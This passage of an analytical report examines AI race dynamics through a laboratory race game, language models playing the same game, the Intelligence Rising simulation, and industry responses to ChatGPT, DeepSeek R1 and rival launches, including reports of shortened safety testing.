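The same pattern counts partly against the prediction that rivals exploit restraint, because people were more likely to play Safe after their rival had played Safe. But they still often responded to a Safe move with an Unsafe one. Given the overall Unsafe rate of 58%, a simpler regression in the paper implies that people played Unsafe roughly 46% of the time after a Safe move by their rival and 67% after an Unsafe one.

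The results on position only weakly support the prediction that a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks. The prediction that high perceived risk weakens racing fails between 60% and 90% risk, and the lower-risk group gives it only doubtful support. The experiment could not test the effects of enmity or extra competitors, because every race was between two strangers.

### Language models in the same race

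Pham and colleagues, a team that includes Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, average Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The models also responded to risk in very different ways. For five of them, the researchers report Unsafe play over whole races at each level, based on 20 players per cell:

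| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from round two) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, as race models predict. Claude Opus 5 responded more strongly, playing Unsafe almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. GPT-5.4 nano had nearly the same average as people, but its moves depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

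People also varied much more than GPT-5 nano did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. Part of this gap is to be expected, because sixty games by one language model are more like sixty games by one person than games by sixty people.

Moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking description of the executive in the models' instructions raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

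Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bear on the prediction that more players make a race more dangerous. GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so these results are poor evidence for or against the prediction. The models differ too much from people and from one another to substitute for human participants.

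### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games lack the control of an experiment, but their players have more choices and are better informed. In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play two states and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, which can be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. Teams can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

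*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. AI companies arranged four of the games and think tanks or other non-profits arranged seven, but many others were for students or people on training courses. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance.

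The facilitators give frequencies only in words. When research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" developed. In most games, states raced by proxy by backing their companies, and in a large minority they competed directly. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a "few games", and usually at least one party defected. Companies pressed governments to take AI safety seriously but put most of their own research effort into capability, then rushed to work on safety near the end.

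This is weak evidence on how often real competitors would race. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and then wrote the paper with a colleague who led the review of their recollections. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of the racing into the rules. The game has victory conditions, and its designers intended companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to defect, which may have given players the idea. Gruetzemacher also said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

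The games are more useful for finding moves that race models leave out. In the simplest models, a competitor that falls behind can only cut safety or accept defeat. Players in Intelligence Rising also stole and sabotaged research, and in "quite a few" games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Race models usually assume a single winner, but several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. If any of their systems proved unsafe, the game ended badly.

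### Private risk and small prizes

Unlike race models, the two-player experiment has no shared disaster. A setback hurts only the winner, so a player can avoid all risk by losing. This makes the experiment more like a contest between phone makers than a race towards a catastrophe. If a disaster were shared, people might be more careful because their choices could also ruin someone else, or less careful because part of the damage would fall on others.

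The stakes were also small. Participants were paid £2 plus a bonus of at most £5 for a session of about 20 minutes. Larger stakes might make executives calculate more carefully, or make them more afraid of losing. Participants also played against a stranger they could not talk to, and had no regulators, shareholders or colleagues to answer to.

Fernández Domingos and Han also gave every player a rival and the same prize, so they cannot say how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the fact that Unsafe moves paid more in each round. A new experiment could test this by randomly assigning some people to play alone, others to play for a larger prize, and others to play under a rule that a setback wipes out both players' earnings. Differences in play would then show cause and effect, which is very hard to establish from the behaviour of a few AI companies. The existing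 experiment does suggest that strangers with no quarrel and little to gain may copy each other's risk-taking.

Officials and executives may not play the same way, but some of them can be recruited. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The officials responded to a simulated crisis and had no rival to race.

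## How did rivals respond to ChatGPT and DeepSeek?

People who played a race in the laboratory tended to take risks after a stranger had done so. The launches of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 are the closest the real industry has come to that test, because each surprised many of the people who had to respond. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and showed that the public wanted a kind of product that Google, at least, could already have offered. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Its release showed that the American lead was smaller, and a strong model cheaper to build, than many investors had believed.

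### A chatbot Google already had

Google researchers had developed the core technology behind ChatGPT, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times in December 2022. The company also had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had let only a small number of people try it. In *AI Valley* (2025), the journalist Gary Rivlin says Google had similar technology at least two years before ChatGPT came out.

Google's reasons for holding back became an issue in the American government's antitrust case over its search business. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing the technology had seemed "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about false and toxic answers. The Justice Department argued that Google was protecting its search monopoly. Grant and Metz reported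 that advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue. A person who gets a direct answer has less reason to click on an ad. Rivlin also points to reputation. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 24 hours, after users manipulated it into posting offensive messages, and Rivlin thinks the episode made large companies cautious for years.

Each side in court had a reason to prefer its own version. Raghavan's made the delay look responsible, while the Justice Department needed to show that the monopoly had harmed consumers. Both versions fit Google's conduct up to November 2022, but they imply different reactions to a rival's launch. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from an innovation that replaces the monopolist's own profits. Once a newcomer launches, waiting no longer protects those profits, so the monopolist should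 hurry. But a rival's launch doesn't make false and toxic answers less harmful, so a company that had waited only to avoid that harm should have kept waiting, unless it learned that the public would tolerate the errors.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within six days, Carpenter reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* (2022). According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided within nine days to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Staff under Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had spent weeks preparing for a meeting of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives, about the safety of the company's products. One Friday afternoon, Walker told his staff that the agenda had changed and that they would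 have to make new slides over the next few days. He knew the executives would need persuading to drop their usual caution.

Google's leaders still sounded careful in front of staff and the public. At a company meeting in December, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Pichai and Jeff Dean, head of AI research, replied that Google's models were just as capable as OpenAI's, but that the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, spoke that month of the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", as Curry reported in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (2022).

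Meanwhile, Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, drawing on a memo and an audio recording, reported that Google had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. According to a second New York Times report, based on an internal slide presentation and reprinted by the Khaleej Times in January 2023, Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since 2019, returned to review the strategy.

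Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023). On 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Pichai announced Google's chatbot Bard, which ran on LaMDA. Google first opened it to "trusted testers" and promised a wider release within weeks (Peers, *What Google’s AI Catch-Up Reveals*). On 7 February, Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used an OpenAI model. Bard opened to the public in March.

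Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In a race model, nobody gains by provoking a rival, because a rival that hurries is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The remark makes more sense in an ordinary market, because Microsoft had little search revenue to lose and Google had a great deal.

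In April 2023 Pichai merged Google's two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* quotes the announcement, which described progress as "faster than ever before" and promised systems that would be both more capable and safer. Google also became less willing to publish its research. Brian Kihoon Lee, who was laid off from Google Brain that January, compared this to moving from peacetime to wartime, when a company also has to care how fast its competitors' share is growing.

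Google announced a separate chatbot about two months after ChatGPT's release but took about a year and a half to make a comparable change to its main product, search. In October 2023, its search engine still gave AI-generated answers only to users who had opted in, with a warning about their limitations. Google added AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear on its results pages, in 2024. These grew out of Project Magi, which Google staff described internally as the "top priority", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

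### Fear, demand or readiness?

Google may have hurried because it feared losing, because it had discovered that people wanted chatbots, or because its products were nearly ready anyway.

Some products clearly were on their way. When the review council met, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, it looked at several that Google already expected to show at its conference in May. One was the third version of AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out prototypes. Readiness also explains how Google could announce a chatbot so soon, but it doesn't explain why Google chose that moment after two years of waiting. Suppose that without ChatGPT, Google would have waited another two years on average and was equally likely to act on any day. The chance of an announcement within 68 days would then have been

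1 − exp(−68/730) ≈ 9%.

Demand could explain Google's response to ChatGPT. Google already had LaMDA, so it learned little about the technology, but it did learn that millions of people would use a chatbot that made mistakes. The danger to its reputation was therefore smaller than it had seemed. A company with no rivals could have learned the same thing from its own trial and launched for the same reason. Investors also responded to the demand. By Stanford University's count, private investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, reached about $25 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure.

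Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, helps to separate demand for chatbots from fear of OpenAI as explanations for rivals' speed. ChatGPT has not been accessible to Chinese users, as Zhao notes in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025), so OpenAI could not easily take Baidu's customers. Baidu nevertheless presented its own chatbot, Ernie Bot, in a pre-recorded demonstration on 16 March 2023, 106 days after ChatGPT's launch. It opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019. A company with little to fear from OpenAI therefore moved almost as fast as Google, which supports demand and readiness as explanations. The comparison is imperfect because Baidu also had Chinese rivals to worry about.

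The evidence of fear comes from inside Google, where one executive described the effort as make or break for the company's future. Google saw a threat to its search business, worth $149 billion a year, and a company in any market would hurry to protect such a business.

The fear may also have eased. In *United States v. Google LLC*, the ruling on how to restore competition, Judge Mehta (2025) notes that no witness at the 2023 trial described AI products as a near-term threat to search engines. Such testimony would have helped Google, because a company with dangerous new rivals looks less like a monopolist. By the time of the ruling, Google's American searches had risen by 1.5% to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews. But it was still far behind in chatbots. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received about 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app, the successor to Bard, received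 140 million.

Rivals could respond quickly because they were already prepared, and ChatGPT probably prompted them to do so. But they learned of both the demand and the competitive threat from its release, so the order of events cannot show how much each mattered.

### Did Google lower its standards?

The slide presentation from January 2023 is the best evidence on safety. Under an initiative called "Green Lane", Google pressed the employees who check its technology for fairness and ethics to approve new AI products faster. Product teams would do some reviews themselves, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for the search engine with chatbot features. For other products, the standard was lower, and Google would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading content rather than prevent it.

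Some of these changes may have sped up reviews without making them worse, for instance by cutting the time a product sat in a queue. But lowering the bar weakens the standard, and moving Trust and Safety staff to product work shifts effort from safety to speed, as race models predict. Google made these plans although its own analysis showed that its tools were worse than OpenAI's at detecting hateful, sexual and violent content.

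Google's next steps were more cautious than the slides suggest. It gave Bard to selected testers first and kept AI answers in search optional for months. According to the Justice Department's filing, Google tuned the model behind AI Overviews to be more factual, which made it somewhat less creative. Accuracy also helps a search engine commercially, so this doesn't show that Google was willing to sacrifice profit for safety. Google hasn't published how many people or days it devoted to safety testing before and after ChatGPT. With 20 products on the way, it could have increased its total safety work while doing less for each product.

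Some errors did reach the public. An early advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known. Ten days after launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges because longer ones had produced threats and declarations of love. Both failures were more like the phone maker's faulty battery than a disaster that ruins every competitor, because much of the damage fell on the company that had hurried, and that company could correct its product.

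### Why DeepSeek surprised investors

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model, o1, in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers could run it.

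Training had apparently been cheap too. DeepSeek put the computing cost at $5.6 million for the base model and about $294,000 for a later stage. Estimates for comparable American models ran from $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 to $192 million for a version of Google's Gemini. DeepSeek's figure for the base model left out earlier research and experiments testing each part of the design, and some analysts doubted the figure.

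DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December 2024, a month before share prices reacted. Public attention peaked a week after R1's release on 20 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) recounts that by 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, had lost roughly $590 billion in market value. But a person in the industry told Fortune (2025) that many in the field already knew Chinese start-ups were no longer behind. The day of the crash is therefore a poor measure of when rival developers learned about DeepSeek.

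Taboga compares the fall with the reaction to Kimi K3, a model that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released in July 2026:

| Change in share price or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
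| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | Not listed | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 was close to the best American models but not especially cheap, and other Chinese developers suffered the heaviest losses. After R1's launch, the heaviest losses were among chip suppliers. Investors seem to have worried more that AI would need fewer chips than that DeepSeek would beat American developers. Meta, which builds AI models and buys huge numbers of chips, even gained a little. Taboga describes these changes but does not estimate how much of each the launches caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

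Zhao tried to remove the effect of general market movements with an event study. For each company, the calculation is

cumulative abnormal return = sum over the period of (actual return − expected return).

The expected return is based on how a company's shares usually move with the overall market and with the gaps in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. Between 21 and 28 January, AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return (actual minus expected) of −4.6%.

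Companies likely to use AI did better. Zhao identified them by counting mentions of generative AI in their calls with investors during 2023 and 2024, before R1's release. They gained 1.2% relative to companies that had not mentioned it, or about $200 billion in market value across 733 companies, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost. As a check, Zhao repeated the analysis for the days before the release, and again with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI, and found no significant effect in either case.

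The estimate for suppliers may be too small because Zhao's period includes good news for chip makers. On 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Investors may also have overreacted to R1. *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reports that some on Wall Street were already saying so the next day. In any case, share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so they can show that R1 was a shock, but not that any developer hurried or tested less because of it.

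### Did OpenAI bring its releases forward?

On the evening of the crash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. He also promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

OpenAI's plan to release o3-mini predated R1, so the release within a week is weaker evidence for the second prediction than it looks. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December and said it would arrive around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman thanked outside safety testers and said o3-mini would be out in about two weeks. It arrived exactly two weeks later. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested at the time that the promise Altman made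 in response to DeepSeek might refer to o3, which was already unveiled. Futurism noted that Altman had also promised "very cool stuff" on 20 January, a week before the crash. The full version of o3, which OpenAI had planned to release shortly after o3-mini, came out only in mid-April.

OpenAI may have hurried something else, such as its research tool, deep research, which it released on 2 February without having announced a date. But of the two models with known schedules, one came out on time and the other late.

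R1 may have had more effect on price and access. Altman announced on 23 January that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini. OpenAI charged developers $4.40 per million output tokens for the model, 63% less than for its predecessor, o1-mini, but twice what DeepSeek charged for R1. R1 can't explain the whole reduction, because OpenAI had already presented o3-mini as a low-cost model in December.

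OpenAI also changed its position on open models. It had said that one reason not to release them was that Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. In a public Q&A after o3-mini came out, Altman conceded that OpenAI had lost some of its lead. Pastor reported that he also said OpenAI might have been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI announced an open-weight model in the spring and released two, called gpt-oss, in August. The person Fortune interviewed did not think DeepSeek was the main reason.

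A developer that expected a winner-take-all race would have little reason to give rivals a model. OpenAI gave away fairly little, because it kept its strongest models to itself. Taboga compares this with how software companies adapted to free programs from the 1990s on, by selling services around them. Taboga also lists Google's open Gemma models among the developments after R1. But Google had released the first of them in February 2024, so its policy of releasing open models cannot have begun as a reaction to DeepSeek.

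### Spending went up

The companies that bought the chips increased their budgets, although they should have cut them if cheap models meant that AI needed fewer chips. On 4 February 2025, eight days after the crash, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion that year, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Meta, which had announced a budget of $60 billion to $65 billion on 24 January, raised it to $64 billion to $72 billion in April. Altman said that computing power was more important than ever. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

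Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, an old observation about coal that using a resource more efficiently can increase how much of it people consume. If a task needs half as much computing, total demand for computing still rises when people run more than twice as many tasks. On the marketplace OpenRouter, usage grew from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 64% to 23%, but use of these models still grew almost fortyfold.

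A race could also have raised spending, since a developer that has lost part of its lead may buy more chips to win it back. Budgets don't show whether spending rose for this reason or because of ordinary growth in demand, and companies usually plan them months ahead. The budgets Alphabet and Meta announced within two weeks of the crash show only that DeepSeek did not prompt them to cut back.

### Two shocks and two kinds of response

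The second prediction, that competitors speed up when a rival does, fits the response to ChatGPT much better than the response to R1. One reason may be that Google stood to lose its main source of income, while OpenAI mostly faced pressure on its prices. Another may be that Google had years of unreleased work to draw on, whereas OpenAI was already releasing models soon after finishing them and had little left to bring forward. If so, a shock should hurry a cautious company more than one that is already rushing. OpenAI reacted more strongly to Google's Gemini, over which Altman declared a code red in December 2025 (Goldman, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, 2025).

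DeepSeek's R1 is the better test of the first prediction, that a leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, because Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's lead had shrunk. In July 2025, he postponed the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss to allow more safety tests, even though Chinese companies were by then publishing strong open models. This is weak evidence against the prediction. The testing of o3-mini is not evidence for or against it, because OpenAI had finished its outside testing before R1 appeared.

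The response to ChatGPT is weaker evidence about leads. Google thought its models were as good as OpenAI's, so it had lost its position with the public rather than a technical lead. It then lowered its standards for some products, which loosely fits both the first prediction and Stafford and colleagues' model of a laggard that cuts corners to catch up.

Pressure on Google's safeguards also continued after the company had caught up technically. In early 2025, Brin wrote to Google's AI researchers complaining that its products had too many filters and urging the company to trust users more. The note is evidence of impatience at the top of the company but not of weaker testing, because filters can annoy users without making anyone safer.

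The fourth prediction holds that enmity makes companies race, so a Chinese challenger should have provoked a sharper reaction than an American one. Instead, Google reorganized in response to OpenAI, an American company, while OpenAI welcomed DeepSeek and largely kept to its schedule. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because Google and OpenAI stood to lose different amounts, and that difference could easily outweigh any effect of enmity. Enmity may also have mattered more to governments than to companies. President Donald Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, The Hill reported, while Altman seemed untroubled even by the idea that rivals would train their models on the output of OpenAI's.

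ChatGPT's launch also bears on the third prediction, which concerns restraint. Google held back LaMDA, and Anthropic held back its own chatbot in 2022, both without any agreement with rivals. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI launched ChatGPT to exploit Google's caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back only while the other does. Google's restraint was about as fragile, since it had lasted at least two years but gave way nine days after a rival's launch.

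## Do rival launches hurry releases and shorten safety testing?

ChatGPT and R1 were unusual shocks. More often, a somewhat better model comes from a rival that a developer has watched for years. If developers speed up when their competitors do, these routine launches should also make them release their own models sooner. If a smaller lead makes developers less careful, they should spend less time on safety tests. Launch dates are public, but developers rarely say how long they tested a model.

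### Launch dates since 2023

The table lists the main models of five American developers and several Chinese ones, but leaves out most small models and minor updates. Most dates from late July 2026 onwards come from a log of new models kept by Willison (2026), a programmer who tries them out.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep) | o3-mini (31 Jan), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6 Sol (Sep), GPT-6.2 (17 Nov) |
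| Anthropic | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul) | Claude 3 (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), a further model (16 Apr), Fable 5 (early Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (about 1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) |
| Google | PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini (6 Dec) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (about 2 Sep), Gemini 4 Argon (Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (about 10 Nov), Gemini 4 Neon (18 Nov) |
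| Meta | Llama 2 (18 Jul) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 (23 Jul) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug) and 1.3 (2 Sep), Muse Wonder (Oct), Muse Ember (9 Nov) |
| xAI (SpaceXAI in 2026) | Grok (4 Nov) | Grok-2 (13 Aug) | Grok 3 (17 Feb), Grok 4 (9 Jul), Grok 4.1 (17 Nov) | Grok 4.5 (Jul), Grok 4.7 (Sep) |
| Chinese developers | Baidu's Ernie Bot (31 Aug) | DeepSeek-V3 (26 Dec) | DeepSeek-R1 (20 Jan), Moonshot's Kimi K2 (11 Jul) | DeepSeek V4 (Apr), Kimi K3 (Jul), Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 Oct), Z.ai's GLM-5.4 (23 Nov) |

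The table lists 38 launches from 2023 to 2025. For 11 of them, a rival launched a model on the same day or within the next seven days. If each year's launches had fallen on random days, this would have happened about eight times, so the excess is small enough that it could be luck. The list is short and hand-picked, and this descriptive check can't show why any developer chose its date.

With a longer list, coincidences would be almost inevitable. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google* counts more than 195 product updates by those three companies in 2025, about 120 of them by OpenAI's two rivals. At that rate, an OpenAI update has a 90% chance of being followed by a rival's within a week by coincidence alone.

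By the second half of 2026 this was nearly true of new models too. Between 9 July and 23 November, the developers in the table and a few other Chinese companies launched about 35 general-purpose models, including smaller ones. If the dates were random, the chance of a rival launch in the week after one of OpenAI's would be about 77%, compared with 44% in a year with 30 rival launches. Four companies launched five models between 9 and 18 November. With random dates, about 11% of ten-day periods would have at least five launches, so one such cluster in four and a half months is unremarkable.

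Same-day launches are more striking, but at the companies' recent pace, chance alone would produce about one pair a year. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called "dueling models". In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol about an hour after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Each company made about six launches in the 98 weekdays from 9 July to 23 November. If launch dates were random, the expected number of same-day pairs in that period would be 6 × 6/98, or about 0.37, and the chance of at least one would be 31%.

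Some of these coincidences came from delays. In early August 2025, OpenAI released its open models and GPT-5, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, all within three days. Kurenkov and Harris (2025), in *#219*, took the week as a sign of how competitive the industry was, although Altman had postponed the open models in July to allow more safety tests.

### Why a rival might rather wait

Clustered launches would not support Qi's theory, because its prediction of joint releases doesn't follow from its assumptions. Qi assumes that an AI model improves the longer a firm works on it, and that the first firm to release takes a fixed share of the market. In the paper's example, that share is 70% and both firms release at time 0.38, while a firm with no rival would wait until time 2.40.

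If both firms release together, they split the market and each earns about 0.15. A firm that lets its rival go first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21, or about 40% more, because it sells a much better model to the remaining 30% of the market. Joint release is therefore not an equilibrium. On these assumptions, one firm should launch early and the other much later.

In Zhang and colleagues' commercial model, rivals also space out their launches. Real developers often launch close together, so these models may leave out something that puts late launchers at a disadvantage, such as the press attention that goes to the newest AI model.

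### Launches aimed at a rival

The best evidence that a rival's plans set a launch date and shortened testing comes from the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to go before Google. According to the Washington Post, staff compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the date, and the company sent invitations to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

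The timing of GPT-4o's launch supports the prediction that developers hurry when a rival does, but it can be explained without a race model. Google holds its conference every May, and any company might want to draw attention away from a competitor's event. OpenAI also held back the new voice mode it demonstrated at the launch. The first users got it only at the end of July, and OpenAI attributed the delay partly to work on getting the model to refuse certain content.

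OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3 is weaker evidence that rival launches hurry releases than the dates suggest. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Altman declared the code red in early December, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes Gemini 3 as having set off a flurry of releases. But OpenAI said customers had been trying out GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*), so the model must have existed before the code red.

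Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". A company that wants to look confident would say this whether or not it had hurried. The early access shows that the model was ready for customers to try, but not that its safety tests were complete. Qi writes that managers overruled employees who had asked for more time. That would be good evidence of pressure, but Qi does not identify the source, and the employees may have wanted the time to improve the product's quality.

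Race models predict that effort will move from safety to speed, but during its code red, OpenAI mostly moved staff and computing power from other products to ChatGPT.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol an hour after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5. These are the best-documented close launches of that year, but Willison's log contains no evidence of why OpenAI launched when it did. OpenAI could not have built, tested or priced a model in an hour. It may have known Anthropic's date in advance, picked the same day by coincidence, or had a finished model ready and announced it when Anthropic launched. In the last case, Anthropic's launch changed the timing of the announcement by hours or days and need not have affected testing.

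Developers can also announce a model before most people can use it. On 3 September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and said that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and outside programmers would get it over the coming days. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon for selected computer-security specialists two weeks before opening it to the public. A staged release lets a developer respond quickly to a rival's news while it continues testing. Because a developer under pressure may bring forward the announcement but not general access, anyone who compares launch dates has to choose which of the two to use.

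OpenAI did not always hurry when it was behind. By August 2026, Anthropic had overtaken it in annualized revenue, with more than $65 billion to OpenAI's roughly $40 billion, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Time cover story. OpenAI's Astra still had to wait for new safety measures. 爱范儿 adds that neither company had advanced the frontier for nearly two months, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and it led one widely used ranking.

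### From six months to days

Because training takes months, a rival's launch can usually affect only the last stage before a release, which includes much of the safety testing. Developers have less room to hurry safely when tests are short, because launching a week early removes half of a two-week test but only about 4% of a six-month one.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, testers had only days to examine o3, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the process (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). People involved said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.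 One current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

These figures measure different things. GPT-4's six months cover roughly the whole period between the end of training and release, when OpenAI was also improving the model. The single week for GPT-4o covers one set of tests, and the days for o3 are the time some staff and outside groups had for testing. Comparing about 180 days with seven therefore overstates how much testing time fell. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test of a few days would probably have missed them unless the methods had improved a great deal.

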